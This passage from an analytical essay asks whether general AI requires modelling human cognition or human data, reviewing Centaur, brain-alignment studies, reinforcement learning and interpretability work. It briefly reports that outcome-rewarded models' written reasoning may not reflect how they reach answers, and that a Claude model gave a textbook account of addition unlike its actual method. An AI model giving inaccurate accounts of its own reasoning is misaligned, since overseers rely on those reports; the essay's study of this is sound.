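A third result comes closest to the ability in premise 1, the design of better machines. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same in every case, carried them out. Claude used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The study isolates one part of research and uses a small sample of problems. Still, people usually attribute skill in choosing experiments to judgement and long experience, and the model showed this skill although nobody had first explained how human researchers acquire it.

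These results are hard to reconcile with the view that engineers must wait for a theory of the brain. But the models also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including work by mathematicians and AI researchers, and that writing may have supplied some of what such a theory would have provided.

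## Whether learning from human text is a way of modelling the mind

A language model is first trained to predict text, most of which people wrote. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts its weights to make the word that actually comes next more probable. This procedure contains no description of a mind. But what people write depends on what they believe and want, so someone who doubts that AGI can be built without modelling human cognition can argue that the text supplies the model of human thought that the builders left out.

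*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a text that offers evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Knowledge of vegetables is little help in predicting how the text continues, because a good prediction depends on what else someone who believes in sentient rutabagas is likely to believe.

Andreas tested the idea with 10,000 artificial documents from three kinds of imaginary author. The first kind believed a set of statements A, the second a different set B, and the third everything in both. Each document listed ten statements its author believed, without identifying the author. If A and B are equally large and do not overlap, an author who believes everything has only a 1 in 32 chance of choosing five statements in a row from A. After five such statements, the author therefore almost certainly believes only A, and the best prediction is that the next statement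 has a 98.5 per cent chance of coming from A. A predictor that ignored authors would give 50 per cent.

A small network that Andreas trained only to predict these documents learned to keep track of the author. A simple formula applied to its internal activity at the fifth statement identified the kind of author with 98 per cent accuracy, about as good as five statements allow. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues found something similar with real text, in a network they trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units came to indicate whether a reviewer was expressing approval, and the researchers could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing that unit's value.

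So a network can learn about writers' states of mind from text alone, because doing so improves its predictions. Andreas does not conclude that language models are like people in general. The network in the experiment had no settled beliefs of its own, and knowing which statements an author accepts is much less than knowing how the author thinks.

### Whether good prediction requires human-like thinking

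Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it. Many of those processes are human thoughts, which suggests that a language model needs a more detailed model of human thought to make better predictions.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, endorses Sutskever's point but expects the result to be unlike a human mind. An actress can predict a character's mistakes without being prone to them herself. Predicting a text can also be much harder than writing it. A writer can easily multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a reader who has seen only the product has to factor it to predict the primes. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if language models ended up thinking as people do, because predicting human text is a different and harder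 task than being a person.

Some readers replied that the difference between the tasks matters more to this conclusion than the difficulty. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that people are predictors too, since at one level of description a brain predicts its next sensations. The training task therefore does not show how similar a model's thought processes are to a person's, and researchers have to look inside the models to find out.

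*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examined how language models handle false beliefs. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on one street and leaves, and the owner then moves the truck to another street. To answer where Alice would look for the truck, the model has to use her outdated belief instead of the truck's real location. The researchers copied the outputs of individual attention heads, which each carry out one attention operation in a transformer, from the model's run on one story into its run on another and measured how the answer changed. In Qwen2.5-14B, one group of heads detected that Alice's belief no longer matched the world, and a later group retrieved the answer.

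Mostly the same heads did this when the question was about an old photograph of the truck, or about a Python variable that a program had copied before the original changed. The researchers also used activity recorded from these two tasks to alter the model's processing of the belief stories. Activity from the photograph task shifted the answers 111 per cent as much as activity from the belief stories themselves, and activity from the code task shifted them 75 per cent as much. In people, by contrast, brain imaging suggests that the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, although some researchers dispute this.

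The model can therefore give the same answer as a person while apparently relying on more general mechanisms. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) also reports a fairly general method, in which a model stores references to characters, objects and their states and looks them up when needed. But Sahin and colleagues tested only two models, using simple stories, and they do not rule out additional mechanisms specific to beliefs.

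### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues deliberately built a model of people, which they called Centaur. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions and the more than 10 million choices made by some 60,000 participants. They then took Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, left those weights unchanged, and added new weights equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. They trained only the new weights, counting only errors in predicting the participants' choices. The training took about five days on one chip.

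Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing, and tested Centaur on experiments it had not trained on. They compared it with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had developed for particular kinds of task.

| Test (average loss; lower is better) | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
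| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. The comparison in the third row is less impressive than it looks, because the specialised model used settings from a different task and did little better than random guessing, which would score 1.10.

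Llama came close to the specialised models on familiar experiments before it was trained on any of this data. It may have learned a good deal about human behaviour from ordinary text, but its input also included each participant's earlier choices. Xie and Zhu find in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage over the specialised models comes from patterns in those earlier choices. Centaur still beat those models when Xie and Zhu gave it no information about the task.

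Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an instruction to always choose the letter J. Centaur then predicted participants' real choices less accurately, but still better than the specialised models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding infer that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. The test is weaker than it seems, because Centaur's input still showed participants choosing other letters in earlier rounds, and a program that predicts people should expect someone who has ignored an instruction to keep ignoring it.

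A more serious criticism is that Centaur can predict a person's next choice without being able to behave like a person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two slot machines that swap their chances of paying out halfway through a game. The rule "repeat the last choice" predicts almost every move of a player who switches machines once, but a program that played by this rule would never switch. When Centaur played by itself, it adapted to the swap only weakly, and in some runs it did not adapt at all. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, it made many more errors than people do. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like play on another slot-machine task, but Namazova and colleagues found large differences from human play on it, so how well Centaur simulates people is disputed.

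The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers called Centaur "absurd" in the *Science* article *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025). His team found that the model could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven. Bowers compared Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time by completely different means. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition, and could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity.

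Centaur can still help psychologists develop theories. In one study, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the favourable ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not, and found that people sometimes followed a more reliable expert against the majority. They revised the rule to weigh both considerations, and this theory, developed after Centaur was built, fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

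Centaur also helps distinguish modelling people from solving problems. The extra training made it much better at predicting people, but its scores on standard ability tests mostly stayed about the same. A perfect model of human memory would forget most of a list of 256 digits, and that would be a defect in a machine that designs computers.

### Learning from correct answers

Reinforcement learning can move a language model beyond imitation by rewarding it for results. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026 partly because a program can check the answers to many problems. DeepSeek-R1, an early example, received one reward for a correct final answer and another for using the required format, as *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) explains, but the steps in between were not graded.

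The usual method has the model try each problem several times and compares every attempt with the average:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose two attempts out of eight are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. Training makes the words of the correct attempts more likely and those of the others less likely. A correct answer earns the same reward whether or not a person would have reached it the same way.

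The model still writes its reasoning in human language, which can make it look as if it thinks like a person. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that those answers depend on the written steps. The text can therefore be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer.

#### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

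If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Some researchers therefore suspect that reinforcement learning only draws out abilities that the model had already learned from text. To investigate, they give the original model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

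1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a probability p = 0.01 of succeeding on each independent attempt, it has about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises p to 0.6, the model becomes far more useful, but it may have gained no ability that the original lacked.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study in which ordinary reinforcement learning often improved a model's success on one attempt, but did not increase the range of problems it could solve in many attempts, and sometimes reduced it. The 2026 paper argues that training needs some outside structure, such as a suitable sequence of problems, to get past this limit. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia had already reported in *ProRL* (2025) that a model trained for longer solved some problems that the original failed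 on every attempt.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and the original model gets each one right with probability 0.9. Its chance of completing the proof is 0.9^1000, or about 10^−46. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.999, the chance becomes 37 per cent. The original model could already do each step, but the ability to complete the proof is, for practical purposes, new.

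Both sides agree that reinforcement learning depends on what the model has already learned. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially rare when a subject or style of reasoning is new to the model. Training on human text first makes early successes common enough for reinforcement learning to work.

### The Era of Experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton expect human data to become much less important. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that machines can reproduce many human abilities by imitating people, but probably cannot exceed them this way in many important subjects. A machine that had learned only from what people thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. People moved beyond those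 ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton want machines to do the same.

They also object to rewards based on human judges who rate an answer before seeing its consequences, because a machine cannot learn a good strategy that the judges undervalue. They prefer rewards based on measurements such as a patient's heart rate, a student's exam results or the strength of a new material. The machines they propose would learn continuously over months or years, and might find more efficient ways to reason than using human language.

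Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated some 100 million more while a proof checker tested its work. AlphaProof still relied on human work in other ways. DeepMind built it on a language model already trained on human text, and people had written many of the problems it practised on.

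Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning did not progress from games with exact rules to the open-ended problems of ordinary life, and that human data gave language models their breadth. They also expect a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of independent learning, so they are not proposing to do without human data altogether.

Sutton has since criticised language models more sharply. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that they amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure intelligence as a fraction. Sutton and Javed, his former student, also call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any machine or simulator, so a machine has to keep correcting its approximations. They have founded a company,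 Oak Lab, to build such machines.

Language models have already gone beyond their human data in some subjects. The linear programming algorithm of November 2026, for example, was not in any text a model could have copied. This supports Silver and Sutton's belief that machines can discover things people do not know. But it also counts against treating language models as a dead end, because the system that found the algorithm probably learned much of its mathematics from human writing.

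### Attempts to do without human data

A general system that started without human data would rarely earn a reward. If the correct answer were a particular sequence of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, choosing words at random would produce it about once in 10^94 attempts. AlphaGo Zero avoided this difficulty because even a random game of Go has a winner, so it could learn from every game.

One response to the lack of early rewards is to remove human data only from later training. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a language model invent programming puzzles and learn by solving them, while a computer ran the code to check the answers. The model did better at mathematics and programming than comparable models that had practised on tens of thousands of problems prepared by people. But it had already learned from human text, so the result shows only that a general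 system can do without human exercises.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program that uses no neural network and searches for short programs that explain the coloured grids in Chollet's ARC puzzles. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 and used about 30 seconds of processor time on each. A related version recovered equations from measurements in physics, biology and business. Instead of learning from human writing, as language models do, AlexNot borrows principles from cognitive science, including ideas about the knowledge people start with. It is also far narrower than a language model.

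The most ambitious attempt is Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that it is worth $5 billion and wants to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for games. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes it as "anti-LLM" (opposed to large language models) and says it plans to build "superlearners" through reinforcement learning. The valuation reflects investors' hopes and is not evidence that the method will produce general intelligence.

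### Doing without a theory and doing without data

The evidence strongly supports the claim that engineers can build increasingly general AI without a theory of the mind, but not yet the claim that they can do so without human-made data. The systems that learned without human games or text are narrow, while the most general systems of 2026 were all first trained on a vast amount of human writing.

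A language model contains a partial model of people, since predicting their words requires one. But its builders did not have to supply or understand that model. They also would not have to rewrite the training program if psychologists revised their theory of memory, so training on text does not count as copying the brain's algorithms. The dependence on human text gives little support to critics who want brain science to come first, because the text already exists.

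These machines also depend on the products of human thought, but it is hard to say how much of that dependence concerns minds. A chemistry textbook reveals something about how chemists reason and a great deal about chemicals. A machine might learn the facts about chemicals from experiments instead, though much more slowly.

It would also be odd to require that AGI learn without any human data. The full range of intellectual tasks that people can do includes reading English and discussing history, which neither a child nor a machine can learn without contact with what people have said or written. The requirement makes more sense for the narrower ability in premise 1, designing better machines, because a system could in principle learn this from simulators, proof checkers and experiments.

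## How trained networks resemble and differ from brains

Brains and trained networks have to solve some of the same problems, so they may develop the same solutions even when engineers don't copy the brain. If this happens often, the brain is a good guide to what engineers will need, but capable networks that work differently would show that there is more than one way to be intelligent.

### Predicting brain recordings

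Researchers compare a language model with a brain by giving both the same sentences. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, did this with 43 models and three sets of recordings. In one set, people read short passages in a scanner that tracks brain activity through blood flow. In another, five people read 52 sentences word by word while electrodes recorded from their brains. In the third, people listened to stories in a scanner.

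For each place in the brain, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts the response y from the activity x of the model's units:

y = b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

They chose the b's using some of the sentences and tested the formula on the others. The "brain score" is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings would allow.

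GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019, scored close to 100 per cent on the two reading datasets and 32 per cent on the stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. But the ceiling for the passages was only 0.32, so even a model with a perfect score there explained only about a tenth of the variation in the recordings.

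#### How much simple features explain

The scores also depended on the researchers' decision to divide the sentences at random, which meant the formula could be fitted to one sentence in a passage and tested on its neighbour. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds later, whatever the person is reading. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, therefore built a baseline from only which sentences came close together in time, with no information about their words. It predicted the passage recordings better than GPT2-XL did.

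The same team extended the analysis in *Nature Communications*. When Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, kept whole passages for the test, the baseline's score fell to zero. GPT2-XL's score fell too, but stayed above it. They then measured how much of GPT2-XL's remaining success simpler features could account for:

share = 1 − (R²[both] − R²[simple]) / R²[network]

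R² is the fraction of the variation that a formula explains. Suppose the network alone explains 4 per cent, the simple features alone explain 3.8 per cent, and both together explain 4.3 per cent. Adding the network to the simple features gains 0.5 percentage points, an eighth of what the network explains alone, so the simple features account for the other seven-eighths.

| Recordings | Share of GPT2-XL's success that simple features account for | Places where GPT2-XL adds significantly to them |
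|---|---|---|
| Passages | Over 85 per cent | 3.4 per cent |
| Sentences | Over 80 per cent | 4.7 per cent |
| Stories | Nearly 100 per cent | None |

For the sentences and stories, the simple features were only word position and the rate at which words arrived. For the passages, the team added GloVe, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. Position and word rate also accounted for over 98 per cent of an untrained GPT2-XL's success, which Schrimpf and colleagues had taken as a sign that the transformer's design was brain-like. Among models that process words in context, the link between next-word prediction and brain score disappeared.

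Position may not be a trivial feature, though. At many of the electrodes, activity rises as a sentence goes on, possibly because the reader is assembling its meaning. Hadidi and colleagues also limit their conclusion to these three datasets. Of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one had divided its recordings at random. In *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase accepts the correction but points to a study of about 100 people in which models that predicted the next word better did fit the recordings better.

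#### What the resemblance covers

Schrimpf later helped to supervise a stricter study that tested models on entirely new stories or topics. The study, *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), followed eight models through training on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their fit to the brain peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens, then levelled off or declined. Their knowledge of grammar levelled off at about the same time, but their world knowledge and reasoning kept improving.

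This makes sense, because the recordings come from the brain's language network, and people with damage confined to that network can lose their language and still reason or do mathematics. It also means the abilities most relevant to a singularity kept growing after the resemblance had stopped growing. Making models larger does not reliably increase the resemblance. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion weights predicted brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, larger models' predictions match human reading times less well than smaller models' do.

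The strictest test so far, in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026), gave the most negative result. To pass, a model had to beat controls such as random features and time-shifted copies of its own activity, and to reproduce patterns found between one brain recording and another. All 146 comparisons failed. In one dataset, repeated recordings passed the pattern-comparison part of the test, which shows that this part can detect a real likeness. In another, one person's brain failed as a model of another's, so the standard may be too high for some recordings.

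Even a good fit between a network and the brain would not show whether the two use the same method. Vision researchers could compare a network's layers with known stages in the brain, but *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that nobody understands the stages of language processing well enough to do this for language. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024), by Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth, reports that a model's middle layers fit the brain best, although its last layers are best at predicting the next word. The fit may therefore come from generally useful features of language rather than from a shared reliance on prediction.

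In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue for a broader likeness. English speakers say "he drove her crazy" or "he drove her bananas", but not "he drove her sad". A language model handles such patterns without an explicit rule, by representing words as activity spread over thousands of units, and Nastase and colleagues think the brain converged on a similar solution. But they also describe language models as direct descendants of earlier networks that worked this way. Those networks took the idea of many simple connected units from the nervous system, so engineers copied some of the likeness from the brain rather than rediscovering it.

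Brain recordings may be useful to engineers. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes an experiment that adjusted the internal activity of ten language models along directions the models shared with recordings of people's brain activity during tasks. Accuracy on reasoning problems rose by up to 13 percentage points. The models could already reason, so the result is evidence that brain data can help engineers, but not that they need it.

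### Grid cells in trained networks

A grid cell in a rat's brain fires when the rat reaches any of the points that form a triangular lattice across the floor. In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to track its position from its speed and direction, much as a person does when walking in the dark. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns that nobody had programmed, so training seemed to have produced a solution that had also evolved in brains.

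Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), after training more than 11,000 networks. Most learned to track position, but only a small minority developed grid-like units. The result depended on the signals the networks were trained to reproduce, which represent "place cells", cells that respond to a single location. Grid-like units appeared when each artificial place cell had a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition, and all the cells had the same width. They rarely appeared when the researchers used a simple peak or more realistic variation. The chosen width also set the spacing of the grid. The three researchers concluded that earlier work had built much of the result into the training signals.

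Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory already predicted which signals would produce lattices, and that many of the failures came from settings where it predicted none. That is a fair defence, but it implies that tracking position is not enough to produce grid cells. In 2023 Schaeffer, Fiete and others obtained lattices with several spacings without using artificial place cells. They trained the network to have properties that a good code for position should have, such as clearly different activity at different places. The lattice may therefore be a good solution to a harder problem than tracking position alone. Thousands of networks tracked their position without a lattice, so that ability does not require the brain's method.

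### How a Claude model adds two numbers

Similar behaviour is also weak evidence of a similar method. In 2025 Andrea de Varda and colleagues found that the amount of text a reasoning model writes before answering predicts how long people take on the same problem. Hard problems take more work by almost any method, so a model could show this correlation without reasoning as people do. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object to treating the correlation as evidence of human-like reasoning.

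Researchers can sometimes directly examine how a trained network reaches an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a more readable network to imitate the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how its parts influenced one another, then checked their explanations by altering activity inside the original model. One of the problems they studied was 36 + 59.

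The model works on this sum by two routes at once. One estimates the answer from the rough size of the two numbers and gets about 92. The other uses only the last digits and what is in effect a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had learned this explanation from human writing, but its own method came from training to predict the right answer. People also misdescribe their own thinking, so a mistaken account alone does not distinguish the model from a person.

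The mixture of estimation and memory has a loose parallel in the brain. In 1991 Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with brain damage who could no longer do exact arithmetic but still rejected 2 + 2 = 9 as absurd. But nobody has shown that people add by combining a rough total with a separate last digit. Other language models also add in other ways. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found that three of them represent numbers along a spiral and add by something like rotation.

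These are small sums, and Lindsey and colleagues say their technique gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Still, human text contains many descriptions of carrying the 1, and the model learned to repeat the description without using the procedure. Training on human text can evidently produce a human ability by a method the text does not describe.

### The human-like ingredients proposed in 2016

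Cognitive scientists had predicted that AI would struggle without some human methods. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues listed several ingredients that the networks of the time lacked. Infants have an intuitive grasp of physics, for instance that objects are solid and persist over time, and of psychology, in that they treat people as having goals and beliefs. Older learners build causal models, make new ideas by combining old ones, and use past learning to learn faster. They also combine quick recognition with slower planning.

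The paper illustrates the gap with *Frostbite*, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's DQN played for 924 hours and reached less than 10 per cent of the score of a professional who had practised for about two hours. Two of the paper's authors matched the professional after watching a two-minute video and playing for 15 to 20 minutes. People can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as touching every floe exactly once or barely beating a friend, whereas DQN would have needed retraining.

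Later systems acquired several of these ingredients without having them built in.

- **Physics.** In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested V-JEPA, which had learned to predict missing parts of ordinary videos. The researchers showed it pairs of clips, one of which was physically impossible. On one standard test, the impossible clip surprised the model more in 98 per cent of pairs, although it scored below 70 per cent on two others.
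- **Psychology.** Language models can answer questions about other people's false beliefs.
- **Combining ideas.** In 2023 Lake and Marco Baroni gave an ordinary transformer practice on many small invented languages. It then interpreted new combinations of words about as accurately as people did, at a little over 80 per cent. The skill came from the exercises, though Lake and Baroni had designed them for this purpose.
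- **New goals.** A user can now give a language model a new goal in a sentence, without retraining it.

The 2016 diagnosis was partly right. When a reviewer objected that DQN started from nothing while people start with years of experience, Lake and colleagues agreed and said that machines would need rich prior knowledge too. Language models got this knowledge from a vast amount of text instead of from a designer's theory of how infants think. Lake and colleagues had also allowed for this possibility, calling AI without cognitive inspiration "a perfectly reasonable and useful approach".

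*Frostbite* remains difficult for programs to learn quickly. EfficientZero, a 2021 program, passed the typical human score across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, but it still scored far below a person on *Frostbite*.

### Gaps in efficiency and limits on ability

A machine that needs a thousand times as many examples as a person can still learn the task if somebody supplies them. This gap in efficiency makes the machine slower or more expensive to build, whereas a limit on ability would leave some task impossible no matter how much time or money was spent. Only a limit that nobody could remove without copying the brain would refute the claim that general intelligence is separable from human cognition. However, an efficiency gap can act as a limit when too few examples exist. If only 50 people have ever had a disease, a system that needs 50,000 cases cannot learn to recognise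 it from cases alone.

#### Data

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) still lists this gap among the main differences between AI systems and people, along with AI systems' use of learning algorithms that have no known biological equivalent.

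The comparison is not quite fair to machines, because Llama 3 has more factual knowledge than a child needs. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, is a better test because it limits training data to 10 or 100 million words. The best entries in the first year, based on a modified transformer, did better on the organisers' language tests than models trained on trillions of words. But they were trained on the same text hundreds of times, and the tests covered grammar and basic comprehension, not general knowledge. In 2025 the organisers limited training to ten passes through the data.

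One proposal from cognitive science is to teach machines more the way children learn. Many of the contest's 2023 entrants tried ordering the text from easy to hard, mostly without success. In 2024 no entrant beat the organisers' baseline models in the track that combined text with images. Another proposal is to build in whatever evolution gives infants. This is more promising in principle, because whatever evolution provides must fit into the small part of the genome that natural selection preserves. There may therefore be a fairly compact set of biases to find, though nobody has yet specified it.

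The rival proposal is to spend more computing power on the same data. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford combined larger models, repeated passes over the data, stronger penalties on large weights and the averaged predictions of several models. They estimated that this could match ordinary training with about a fifth of the data. A fivefold saving is small compared with a 100,000-fold gap, but it came from standard engineering in a field that had seldom been short of text until then.

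#### Learning after training

People keep learning throughout life, whereas developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it. If they later train it on something new, it may lose what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the model uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change that helps with a new task can worsen performance on an old one. Shankar and colleagues name lifelong learning without such forgetting as one of four critical challenges for brain-inspired AI.

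Brains appear to make important synapses harder to change. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind imitated this by training a network to reduce

error on the new task + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets how strongly to protect the old task. Weights that matter more to the old task therefore change less. The method let one network learn several Atari games in turn, though it played them less well than separate networks did.

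Engineers have also looked for ways to avoid the problem. One is to leave the weights unchanged and let the model write notes that it can later search and read as part of its input. Nastase and colleagues note that GPT-2 could read 1,024 tokens at once, while modern models can read hundreds of thousands or even millions. Another is to change only a small part of the model. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on older general-knowledge questions. Ordinary training cut its score by 89 per cent, while updating only the memory entries most specific to the new facts cut it by 11 per cent.

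The lack of continual learning is closer to a limit on ability than the other two gaps, because notes can store facts more easily than skills, and some jobs depend on months of practice. It is less of an obstacle to an intelligence explosion, because developers can train each new model on what earlier models discovered. Knowledge can then accumulate across a series of models even if no single one learns continually.

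#### Energy

In *Creating Intelligence*, Overmann (2026) contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the megawatts that clusters of AI chips consume. Training does use far more energy than a brain. If the hardware that trained GPT-4 performed 10^11 useful operations per joule, the 2 × 10^25 operations in its training used 2 × 10^14 joules. A brain uses about 2 × 10^10 joules in its first 32 years, or one ten-thousandth as much.

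But a company trains a model once and then runs it for millions of people. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of energy, which is what a brain uses in 43 seconds. If a person would need longer than that to write the answer, Gemini uses less energy than the brain would. Long tasks for AI agents use far more energy, so the comparison depends on the task.

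The proposals from neuroscience start from the fact that most neurons are silent at any moment. Spiking networks imitate this by sending brief all-or-nothing signals only when needed. Shankar and colleagues also want chips that calculate inside their memory, as brains do, because ordinary computers spend much of their energy moving data to and from memory. Intel's Hala Point (2024), one of the largest brain-inspired machines, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts, but it has no general abilities comparable to a language model's.

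Overmann proposes a theory of how brains think as a foundation for AGI. In the theory, each item of information is a small set of active neurons, and learning switches individual connections on instead of adjusting their strength. Given part of a stored set, the memory retrieves the rest. The central algorithm takes about 50 lines of code, and Overmann suggests that both the cerebellum and the neocortex run versions of it. Building AGI on this theory would be modelling human cognition in the full sense that the critics have in mind. So far Overmann describes small demonstrations, such as classifying handwritten digits, and the hardware for a large version is hypothetical. The algorithm's shortness is also weak evidence that the brain uses it, since many short programs can store and retrieve patterns.

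Engineers have found other savings without such a theory. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, because a small part of the network selects which other parts to run. This resembles the brain's sparing use of its neurons, although the selection does not follow any known brain circuit. If chips that calculate inside their memory become practical, engineers could run ordinary transformers on them and save energy as a brain does, without knowing how the brain thinks.
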